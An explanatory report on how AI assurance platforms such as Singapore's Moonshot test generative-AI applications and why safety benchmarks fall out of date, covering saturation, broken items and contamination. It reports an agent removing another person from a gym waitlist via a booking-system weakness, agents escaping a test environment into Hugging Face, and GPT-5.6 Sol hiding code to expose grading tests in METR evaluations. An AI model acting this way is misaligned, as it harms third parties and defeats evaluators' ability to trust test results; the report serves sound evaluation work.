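# Keeping AI assurance platforms and their safety tests valid as generative models change

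## What an assurance platform does and which of its parts can go out of date

An AI assurance platform is the software and procedure people use to test an AI system and document the result. The software connects to the system, runs tests, scores the responses and reports the scores. The purpose is assurance, which means giving someone who must rely on the system evidence that it meets stated requirements. The evidence may be for a regulator, a bank that wants to buy a chatbot, or the firm that built the chatbot and must decide whether to release it.

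These systems run on large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to produce text. Nobody can tell how an LLM will behave by reading its code, and it can give different answers to the same question, so the evidence has to come from tests. Tests go out of date quickly because their designers write them for the models, attacks and laws of the time, and a platform that nobody maintains keeps using them after those have changed.

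Singapore has published both a procedure for testing LLM-based applications and the software to carry it out. The procedure is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published version 1.0 in January 2026. The software is Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's not-for-profit subsidiary. Ecosyste.ms' *Moonshot*, an entry in an index of open-source code, lists 0.7.6 as the latest version. The repository last changed on 3 February 2026, when its developers described the toolkit as a beta.

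The kit is voluntary, but the AI Verify Foundation checks the competence of commercial testing firms against guidelines such as this one before it accredits them, as it explains in *AI Tester Accreditation*. The first five accreditations, granted on 14 October 2026, last only a year so that standards keep up with the technology, as the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*.

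### Benchmarks, red teams and judges

The *system under test* is the model together with the instructions, filters, tools and data sources that shape its answers. An *item* is one test prompt or task together with its scoring rule. A *fixed benchmark* is a set of items that testers give unchanged to every system and score with one method. IMDA likens it to an exam with an answer sheet. Testers can use a fixed benchmark to compare systems, but only on what its items cover.

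A benchmark can easily miss rare failures if it has too few prompts. If a system fails on a share *p* of prompts, and a tester tries *n* of them independently, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. IMDA says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. But by this formula, 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing a failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000.

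*Red teaming* means people or programs searching for inputs that make a system fail. A red teamer can read each response before choosing the next prompt, so the method suits long conversations and attacks that nobody has catalogued yet. In automated red teaming, a second LLM sends the target a prompt, scores the response and rewrites the prompt until the safeguards fail. IMDA describes such an exercise on AskMax, Changi Airport Group's chatbot for travellers' questions. The testing firm Prism Eval attacked it in six categories of behaviour, from disinformation to violence, and an LLM scored how misleading or unsafe each reply was.

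That scoring LLM is a *judge*, meaning the model, classifier or rule that decides whether a response counts as safe (IMDA calls it an "evaluator"). A simple rule, such as an exact match with the answer key, is cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it misses paraphrases. A general-purpose LLM with written criteria can recognise paraphrases, but it may give different verdicts between runs or favour longer answers. Developers can also train a model for one kind of judgement, which makes it more consistent but less useful for anything else. IMDA wants human experts to check a sample of the verdicts in every case, especially where the stakes are high.

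### One test, from connection to report

IMDA gives the example of a retailer's customer-service chatbot. It should correctly state the refund policy for a television, but politely decline to say whether parents should be held responsible for their children's crimes, because that question is outside its domain.

The tester first connects the platform to the chatbot. Moonshot does this through a *connector*, code that sends prompts to a system and returns its responses. The AI Verify Foundation supplies connectors for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, but the tester writes the connector for an application on the retailer's own server.

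Next comes the choice of risks. IMDA lists five that companies commonly face:

- hallucination and inaccuracy, where the output is wrong or made up;
- bias in decision making, where recommendations are systematically unfair to some group;
- undesirable content, which is socially harmful, illegal or against the company's policy;
- data leakage, where the application reveals sensitive information;
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which try to override the safeguards.

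The tester narrows the list by writing down how people will commonly use the application, asking which of the five risks each use raises, and deciding which are serious enough to cause legal, reputational or physical harm. The retailer's chatbot could misstate refund terms. Adversarial prompts also matter because the chatbot is open to the public and accepts free text, and leakage matters if it can look up customers' orders. Bias matters less as long as the chatbot makes no decisions about people. IMDA advises a small test even for a risk that seems immaterial, as basic hygiene.

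The tester then sets a *threshold*, the passing mark. IMDA advises doing so before the test, so that the scores don't influence the choice, but accepts later changes if the tester can justify them. A benchmark should show no failures involving illegal output or topics such as self-harm. In other cases the threshold can be relative, requiring the application to do no worse than the human staff who did the job before, competing applications, the underlying model or its own previous version. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, uses a default of 95% safe responses in Litmus, its testing service with 1,600 prompts. Because this allows 80 unsafe responses over the full set, GovTech also calls for an investigation after even one failure in high-stakes cases.

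No public benchmark will do for the refund questions, so the retailer writes its own test items by pairing likely questions with correct answers from its documents. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Ready-made items exist for undesirable content. Moonshot packages them as *recipes*, and a set of recipes is a *cookbook*. Each recipe joins a dataset to a metric and can also include a template for wording the prompts and a scale from A to E, according to *aiverify-moonshot*, the AI Verify Foundation's description of an early version. According to the foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the cookbook for undesirable content includes AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, with 100 prompts for most types of hazard, and the one for adversarial prompts has 251 prompts that try to smuggle in new instructions.

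In the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Benchmarks*, the tester sets up a run by choosing the system and the cookbooks, naming the run and entering how many prompts to draw from each dataset, where zero means all of them. The *harness* is the code that then presents items to the system, manages its context and tools, and records what it does. Because responses vary, IMDA recommends repeating the test and looking at the lowest and highest scores as well as the average. A tester without the resources for that may run the full set once and repeat only a part, such as the prompts that drew borderline responses.

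Scoring a long answer takes some care. IMDA suggests splitting it into separate claims and computing two figures:

precision = accurate claims in the output ÷ all claims in the output

completeness = accurate claims in the output ÷ all claims in the expected answer

Suppose the chatbot makes five claims about returning a pair of headphones, four of them accurate, and the retailer's reference answer contains six claims, including those four. Precision is 4/5, or 80%, and completeness is 4/6, or 67%. Which figure matters more depends on the use. Here precision matters more, because a customer can ask about something the chatbot left out but can't tell that a stated deadline is wrong.

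Finally, the tester compares the scores with the threshold and reports the results. Moonshot produces a web page report for each system, along with a data file of the detailed results, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Running benchmarks*. If the chatbot does not meet the threshold, the retailer makes changes and repeats the relevant tests.

### Testing a model and testing an application

Pointing Moonshot at the LLM inside the chatbot, or quoting the developer's published test results, would have saved the retailer most of this work but would not have tested the whole application. IMDA treats the developer's results as one indication of how likely a risk is. The application also includes an input filter, a system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions to the model), a store of company documents from which the chatbot retrieves passages, and an output filter. Each can make the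 application safer or less safe than the model alone. An output filter may catch a harmful reply from the model, but the chatbot can also leak customer records that the model alone could not access. If the retailer has trained the model further on its own data, that training may have eroded the developer's safeguards.

For this reason, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA required testers in their Global AI Assurance Pilot to examine the application and not just the underlying model, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The 2025 pilot paired testing firms with companies using generative AI, and a Global AI Assurance Sandbox now brings the two groups together. Alex Leung, a co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, complained to The Straits Times in *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers simply run public datasets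 or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He called that a starting point and said that proper tests have to fit the application's uses, connected tools and data flows.

Even a test of the whole application can mislead, because the application can reach a correct answer through a faulty process. The chatbot might retrieve an irrelevant document and still state the refund terms correctly, by luck or from what the model learned in training. IMDA therefore separates *output testing*, which examines only the application's inputs and outputs, from *component testing*, which examines its internal parts. A tester can test one component alone, or switch it off and see how the application's behaviour changes.

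### How each part ages

**Items** go out of date when models become too good at them or have trained on them. *Saturation* occurs when the best systems all score near a benchmark's maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them, so a correct answer may show memory instead of ability. Items are also revised, and platforms do not always carry the newest version. In January 2026, IMDA listed version 4 of the prompt-injection test in CyberSecEval, Meta's security benchmark, as available in Moonshot. In February, the AI Verify Foundation still listed version 3 in its documentation, with the upgrade to come.

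A **harness** goes out of date when systems start to work in ways that it cannot present or record. A harness that sends a prompt and stores the reply is enough for a simple chatbot but not for an *agent*, a system that uses tools and acts on a user's behalf. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes an agent whose user wanted a place in a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A harness that stored only the final result could have logged this as a success.

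The **test environment** is the set of files, accounts, tools and network connections that a system can reach during a test, often imitations of real ones. It goes out of date when the real services change, or when a more capable system can escape it or tell that it isn't real. In July 2026, as The Straits Times also reported, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. A subtler problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

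A **judge** goes out of date when the systems it marks produce responses it cannot assess, or when what counts as an instance of the harm being tested changes but the judge's criteria do not. This change in what counts as the harm is called *concept shift*. For example, a harmless phrase may become a coded insult, and a judge with last year's criteria will pass it. In February 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation, Moonshot's tests for the Starter Kit used Llama-Guard-2-8B and GPT-4o as judges. Both models date from 2024.

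The **threshold** goes out of date when failures start to have more serious consequences or when its reference point changes. For example, a threshold of "no worse than competing applications" changes as the competitors get better or worse.

The **list of risks** goes out of date when systems gain abilities, or lawmakers add duties, that its writers did not foresee. In Singapore, IMDA's draft of May 2025 named four risks, as PR Newswire reported in *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025), and version 1.0 added bias in decision making. A month after version 1.0 came out, the AI Verify Foundation still listed four in Moonshot's documentation. On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched a separate starter kit for agents. In it, IMDA asks testers to follow an agent's entire trajectory, including the tools it used, the information it accessed and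 whether it kept within its permissions, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*.

Any of these parts can go out of date without causing an error message. In the AI Verify Foundation's tutorial *Running your first test*, newcomers set the number of prompts to one, and Moonshot still returns a report. The software cannot check whether the items were worth running. Suppose the retailer's chatbot scored 97% in January against a threshold of 95%, and by October the retailer has replaced the model and given the chatbot the power to issue refunds. The January items still run, the judge still marks them, and the score may well be 97% again. That score is correct for those items, but it no longer supports the retailer's claim that the chatbot is safe to put in front of customers, because no item tests whether the chatbot would pay out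 money it should not.

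## Why safety tests fall behind the models they test

The retailer whose chatbot gained the power to issue refunds could update its test fairly quickly by writing new items about refunds. Most tests take much longer to replace, often many months, while the best available model changes every few weeks. This difference in speed is the main reason safety tests fall behind, and the laws that call for testing change even more slowly.

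### How fast models, tests and rules change

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its count, the lead on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Most companies that build on a model don't switch each time, so any one application changes less often than the lead does. But that pace matters to anyone who has to keep a test hard enough for the best model on the market.

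That pace may be increasing. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, spent 11 weeks at the AI developer Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, and the estimate may overstate the real gain because it rests on tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't examine the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

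Building a test takes longer than seven weeks. METR released its first suite of software tasks in March 2025 and the second version ten months later (METR, 2026), even though all 73 additional tasks came from an existing collection, HCAST. METR had left these tasks out of the first version, and they had since passed its quality checks.

Many tests also need human results for comparison. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt its tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For a day-long task, each successful attempt takes a day of skilled work, and failed attempts don't count toward the mean. Human comparisons therefore become more expensive as models move on to longer tasks.

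People who will work without AI are also becoming harder to find. In a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up software developers, some developers refused to take part or held back work because they expected AI to speed it up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial's method "now unreliable", partly for this reason and partly because many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task is hard to interpret.

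Safety tests often also need experts to label which responses are harmful. The developer of a mental-health benchmark told Li, Tang and colleagues (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026) that he held group discussions with his expert annotators, which he found very hard to schedule, followed by several rounds of labelling. He said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm in their own field.

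Running an existing test also takes time. METR has each model attempt every task six times, which adds up to roughly 1,000 runs per model. This should take about a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR doesn't manage to test every model, and it has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models it hasn't measured.

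Legal timetables run in years. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If the lead kept changing at the rate Epoch AI counted, it would change about seven times between audits. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Meanwhile, companies decide for themselves how much access to give outside evaluators such as METR, as Mother Jones points out.

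Safety tests can stay current even when the law changes slowly. Lawmakers can require developers to test again after any important change (a re-test trigger), and an annual auditor can then check whether they did. An annual audit is much weaker if the auditor examines only the model in service at the time. A law that prescribes a particular benchmark is worse still, because the benchmark may be useless before the requirement takes effect.

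### METR's time-horizon suite

METR's suite tests ability, but METR prioritizes measurements that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI. METR also publishes its task counts and error margins, so the suite is an unusually well-documented case of a test falling behind.

The suite measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such a task much sooner, and the horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours.

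To estimate the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of the best models of the time at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the second version of the suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. It made both estimates before correcting a modelling error in March 2026. A suite whose longest tasks are well beyond current models can therefore become too easy within a year.

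METR tried to prevent this by adding longer tasks. The second version of its test suite has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. This made the estimates for models of late 2025 more precise. With the first version, METR (2026) had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the second version, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

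The improvement did not last. METR already called the new suite "nearly saturated" in its progress report for December to February. On 8 May 2026, 14 weeks after releasing the suite, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

The formula shows why a shortage of long tasks matters so much. Suppose that β is 1 and that all 31 of the long tasks take exactly eight hours. A model with a horizon of 16 hours should solve about 21 of them, and a model with a horizon of 32 hours about 25. A few faulty tasks or lucky runs could account for that four-task difference, even though one horizon is twice the other. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier suite, likewise objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered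 then. It adds that most of those tasks were security and machine-learning exercises, which AI developers train their models to do, so a longer horizon may not carry over to other kinds of work.

The human times for the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured times for six of the 14 long tasks in the first version, but for only five of the 31 in the second. The rest are estimates. If those estimates are twice as high as they should be, any model horizon that depends on them will also be too high.

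In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a further problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three results, depending on how it treated such attempts:

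| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | – |

The upper bound of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures avoids that gap, but gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

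METR assessed the model's risks using the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That judgement may well be right, but an outside evaluator that relies on the developer's scores does not provide a fully independent check. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, and said that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

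These limits apply to the suite METR used until the summer. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has now added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. This update came 28 weeks after the notice about unreliable measurements, which is four times the median time a model stays in the lead.

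So far, faster model development has not brought equally fast development of tests like METR's. METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. None was considered useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is one organisation's judgement of its own kind of test, and models may be better at producing variations on a known attack than at inventing a new evaluation.

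### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tests that don't require timing human experts can also fall behind. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated about 14 months after its launch (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026).

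The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. The wider update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the errors can't explain much of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems, and correct answers to all of them had been marked wrong, the launch score on the sound problems would have been about 9%, still far below 97.6%.

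The corrected version of the benchmark arrived about 11 months after the launch and stayed useful for only about three more months. The people who maintain a hard test need time to find mistakes in the old items as well as to write new ones.

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so its saturation doesn't show that any safety test has failed. It also isn't typical, since AI developers compete openly on it. But quick saturation isn't rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which scored high or very high on a saturation index. These included 42.9% of the benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% of those over five, so newer benchmarks were only somewhat less likely to be saturated.

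### Why developers of safety benchmarks rarely update them

METR and Epoch AI have at least kept revising their tests. To find out what happens to safety benchmarks after publication, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five people who had developed or maintained one, four in industry and one in academia. The interviewees had worked on mental health, bias, toxicity, human well-being, the range of people's values and evaluation methods. In Zoom interviews of about an hour each, held between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked them how they could tell that a benchmark no longer measured what it was meant to, what would make them update it and who would decide. The researchers then coded the transcripts for common themes.

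All five developers knew that benchmarks become outdated. One pointed to the recent wave of harmful advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older benchmark would not cover. Another felt that he was always catching up with online communities as they found new ways around safeguards. Yet only one developer regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

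Benchmark developers said that updating a benchmark takes a lot of time and money, and that they have little incentive to do it. One had planned to maintain his benchmark. His team put it online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone had adopted it, so he had little reason to continue. The developer of a mental-health benchmark needed new, unseen data for an update, and such data was hard to get.

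The one who did update expected from the start that his work would go out of date. He believed that developers' models would absorb any prompt soon after he published it, so he estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset and treated benchmark development as a recurring cost.

The industry participants described a very different practice. Company teams test deployed systems with red teaming, records of what users typed and user feedback, and keep changing the tests in response. The participants said they did not use published benchmarks for this work. Li and colleagues add that companies rarely share their internal tests or let outsiders examine them. Earlier interviews with benchmark users by Hardy and colleagues (2025) also support this point.

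Five interviews are too few to show how common the participants' experiences are. Li and colleagues recruited people mainly through their own professional networks and social media, and they acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear competent. That bias probably makes the main finding more credible, since admitting to not having updated a benchmark is unflattering. The interviews are weaker evidence on how developers respond to concept shift. When a participant had never encountered it, the interviewers asked about a hypothetical case, and participants kept returning to contamination and saturation, which they met more often. The account of company testing also comes from people describing their own field, and the researchers did not inspect the tests.

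### Knowledge, incentive or publication

How a platform's operator would respond to an outdated safety test depends on why the test fell behind. If people don't know that the test has aged, the remedy is better checking. If nobody has a reason to maintain it, someone has to fund or reward maintenance. If newer tests exist but companies keep them private, the operator needs access to them.

The people who build tests seem to know about the problem in general. METR published the warning about its own suite, and all five of Li and colleagues' participants could explain how benchmarks lose their value. Users are in a worse position because, as Li and colleagues note, benchmarks have no system for announcing that they are no longer fit for use, as software libraries do when their developers mark old releases as deprecated. A tester who selects a two-year-old dataset from a platform's menu may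 see no sign that its developer has abandoned it.

A lack of incentive seems to be the larger problem for published safety benchmarks like those in Moonshot. The developer who stopped maintaining his benchmark knew enough to continue, and might have done so if he had seen evidence that people were using it. METR's experience suggests that incentives would not remove the lag entirely. METR had strong reasons to extend its suite and made this a priority in January, but the new measurements did not appear until November. When an item takes experts days to complete and check, money can only partly reduce the delay.

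For a company that only wants to test its chatbot, publishing tests may matter most, because other firms may already have better tests than any it can download. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does share some internal results. It reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. But these figures concern research work rather than safety, and nobody can test another system with only a success rate.

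Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep the items private, since published items can end up in training data and user logs contain private conversations. Li and colleagues therefore ask companies for high-level descriptions of how they test rather than the prompts themselves. Companies could also let outside evaluators see the private material in confidence. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But the public may still be able to check little afterwards, as METR's redacted report shows.

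Li and colleagues also propose that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect information on how people use benchmarks and pass it to their developers. The operator of an assurance platform could do some of this sooner by recording, with its users' permission, which benchmarks they still run, which items every system now passes and where human reviewers disagree with the judge. From such records, the developer who stopped maintaining his benchmark could have learned whether anyone was using it.

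## Checking whether a test still measures what it claims

There are five checks, and a test can pass four of them and fail the other. It makes sense to run them in order of effort, starting with saturation, which shows in the scores alone. An operator who records which items every system now passes already has most of what this check requires. To find broken items, people have to read them, and to find contamination, they have to question the model. Concept shift only shows when the test is compared with recent examples of the harm. To check for evaluation awareness, the tester needs full transcripts and preferably records of real use.

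### Saturation

The warning sign is a cluster of leading systems with nearly the same score. Whether the scores are too close depends on how much they would vary by chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the study of 60 benchmarks that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, provides an index that compares the gap between scores with this chance variation.

The tester takes the five best scores, as fractions, and calls the highest s₁ and the fifth s₅. On a test of *n* independent items, a score *s* has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with an "effective" size of √*n*. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is then

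SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] ÷ √*n* )

and the index follows from it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the five systems tie, R is 0 and S is 1. S falls to 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error and to 0.02 when it equals two. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high from 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that. "High" saturation therefore means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

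Suppose the best system scores 0.97 on a test of 400 items and the fifth-best scores 0.94. The effective size is 20, the standard error is 0.065 and R is 0.46, so S is about 0.81, which is high. If the formula uses the full 400 items with the same scores, the standard error falls to 0.015, R rises to 2.05 and S drops to about 0.015, which is low.

Using the full *n* multiplies R² by √*n*, which lowers every benchmark's index. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change, the order of the benchmarks changed little (the two rankings correlated at 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin, because the boundaries between bins did not move. The index of the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, for example, would fall from 0.92 in their version to 0.14 with the full *n*.

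They chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors. That is sensible for comparing 60 benchmarks, but a tester with one test has little reason to treat 400 independent items as 20. When all 400 items in the example are counted, the gap is 2.05 standard errors, just above the usual 95% criterion of 1.96. A label of "high" is therefore a reason to look closer at a test, but it shouldn't be enough to discard it. If many items are near-copies of each other, though, the full *n* overstates the evidence.

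The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although the leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the benchmark may still distinguish between better models later. The index also covers only the leading models, so if the retailer's chatbot runs on a small, cheap model, a test that no longer distinguishes between the leaders may still distinguish between the models the retailer can afford.

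Twenty-nine benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Akhtar and colleagues found no evidence that keeping a test set private protects it from saturation, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant in the raw comparison. Age was a consistent predictor in a model that estimated its effect together with those of size, popularity, format and other features. Both results can be true because differences in size and other features can hide an effect of age in a raw comparison. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because having more items reduces the standard error, which lowers the saturation index for the same gap.

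These results are only indirect evidence about safety tests, because most of the 60 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, language or coding. AIR-Bench, which takes its risk categories from regulations and policies, is the only dedicated safety benchmark among them. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is closely related and has a moderate index of 0.55.

A saturated safety test can also be a good sign. A benchmark for ranking systems loses most of its value when they tie, but a safety test is usually meant to show that a system meets a requirement. If five chatbots all refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester doesn't need to rank them. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can reflect real mastery if the test is valid and the task clearly defined. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester has to check that the items aren't faulty, out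 of date or already familiar to the systems.

Such a test is still useful for catching regressions, where a new version gets worse at something the old one did well. If the old version gave 398 safe responses out of 400 and the new one gives 388, the drop is about 2.7 standard errors, and the tester has at least ten new failures to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, includes real examples. The model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, on the standard safeguard tests, but it gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly those about illegal substances, and did worse on surveillance and influence operations in longer conversations. Anthropic might have missed these changes if it had dropped the tests because successive models scored alike.

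The tester should therefore stop using a saturated test to rank the leading models, but keep running it on new model versions and add harder items. Rules written in advance are the best way to decide whether to retire the test.

### Broken items

An item is broken if it fails a good response or passes a bad one. Broken items are easier to notice when even the strongest systems keep failing them. OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks, though not about safety, show how to look for such items and how easily people misread the results.

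SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of a bug, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't see. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

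OpenAI's audit found faults in about 82 problems, which is 59.4% of the 138 it reviewed and 16.4% of the full 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the problems most likely to be faulty. But 16.4% may be too low, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Epoch AI separately estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems are invalid, and noted that a looser criterion could put the figure closer to 5%. Some of the difference may come from how strict the reviewers were.

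In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One required a function named exactly "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality missing from the description. In one of these problems, the project's original fix dealt with three issues, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

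OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review examined them. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI named no replacement, and the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

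The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. This is the more dangerous fault in a safety test, because an item that misses an unsafe response records a pass, and few people investigate passes. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding such items because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

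A safety tester should sample both the items that strong systems keep failing and the items that every system passes. Reviewers can decide whether a response is acceptable before they see the recorded verdict, just as OpenAI's engineers assessed each task before they looked at the automated analysis. If the item is sound but the verdict is wrong, the fault is in the judge. The tester then repairs or removes the bad items and rescores earlier systems on the remaining ones. The report should state how many items the reviewers examined and how they chose them.

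Removing a benchmark's broken tasks may still leave its scores inflated. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks, about 30% of the total, were all impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must have passed some of them. Lenient tests explain some of these passes and lucky guesses may explain others, but a model may also have seen the answers.

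### Contamination

OpenAI first suspected contamination in SWE-bench Verified when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement, apparently from memory, that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Any test may be contaminated if a system's success depends on information missing from the prompt, or if the system scores far higher on it than on new items of the same difficulty.

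To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's identifier, description, correct fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to produce details it had not been given, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge rated how much new information the other model produced. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

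All three models reproduced a fix or part of a problem description for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of the description and the correct fix, including line numbers.

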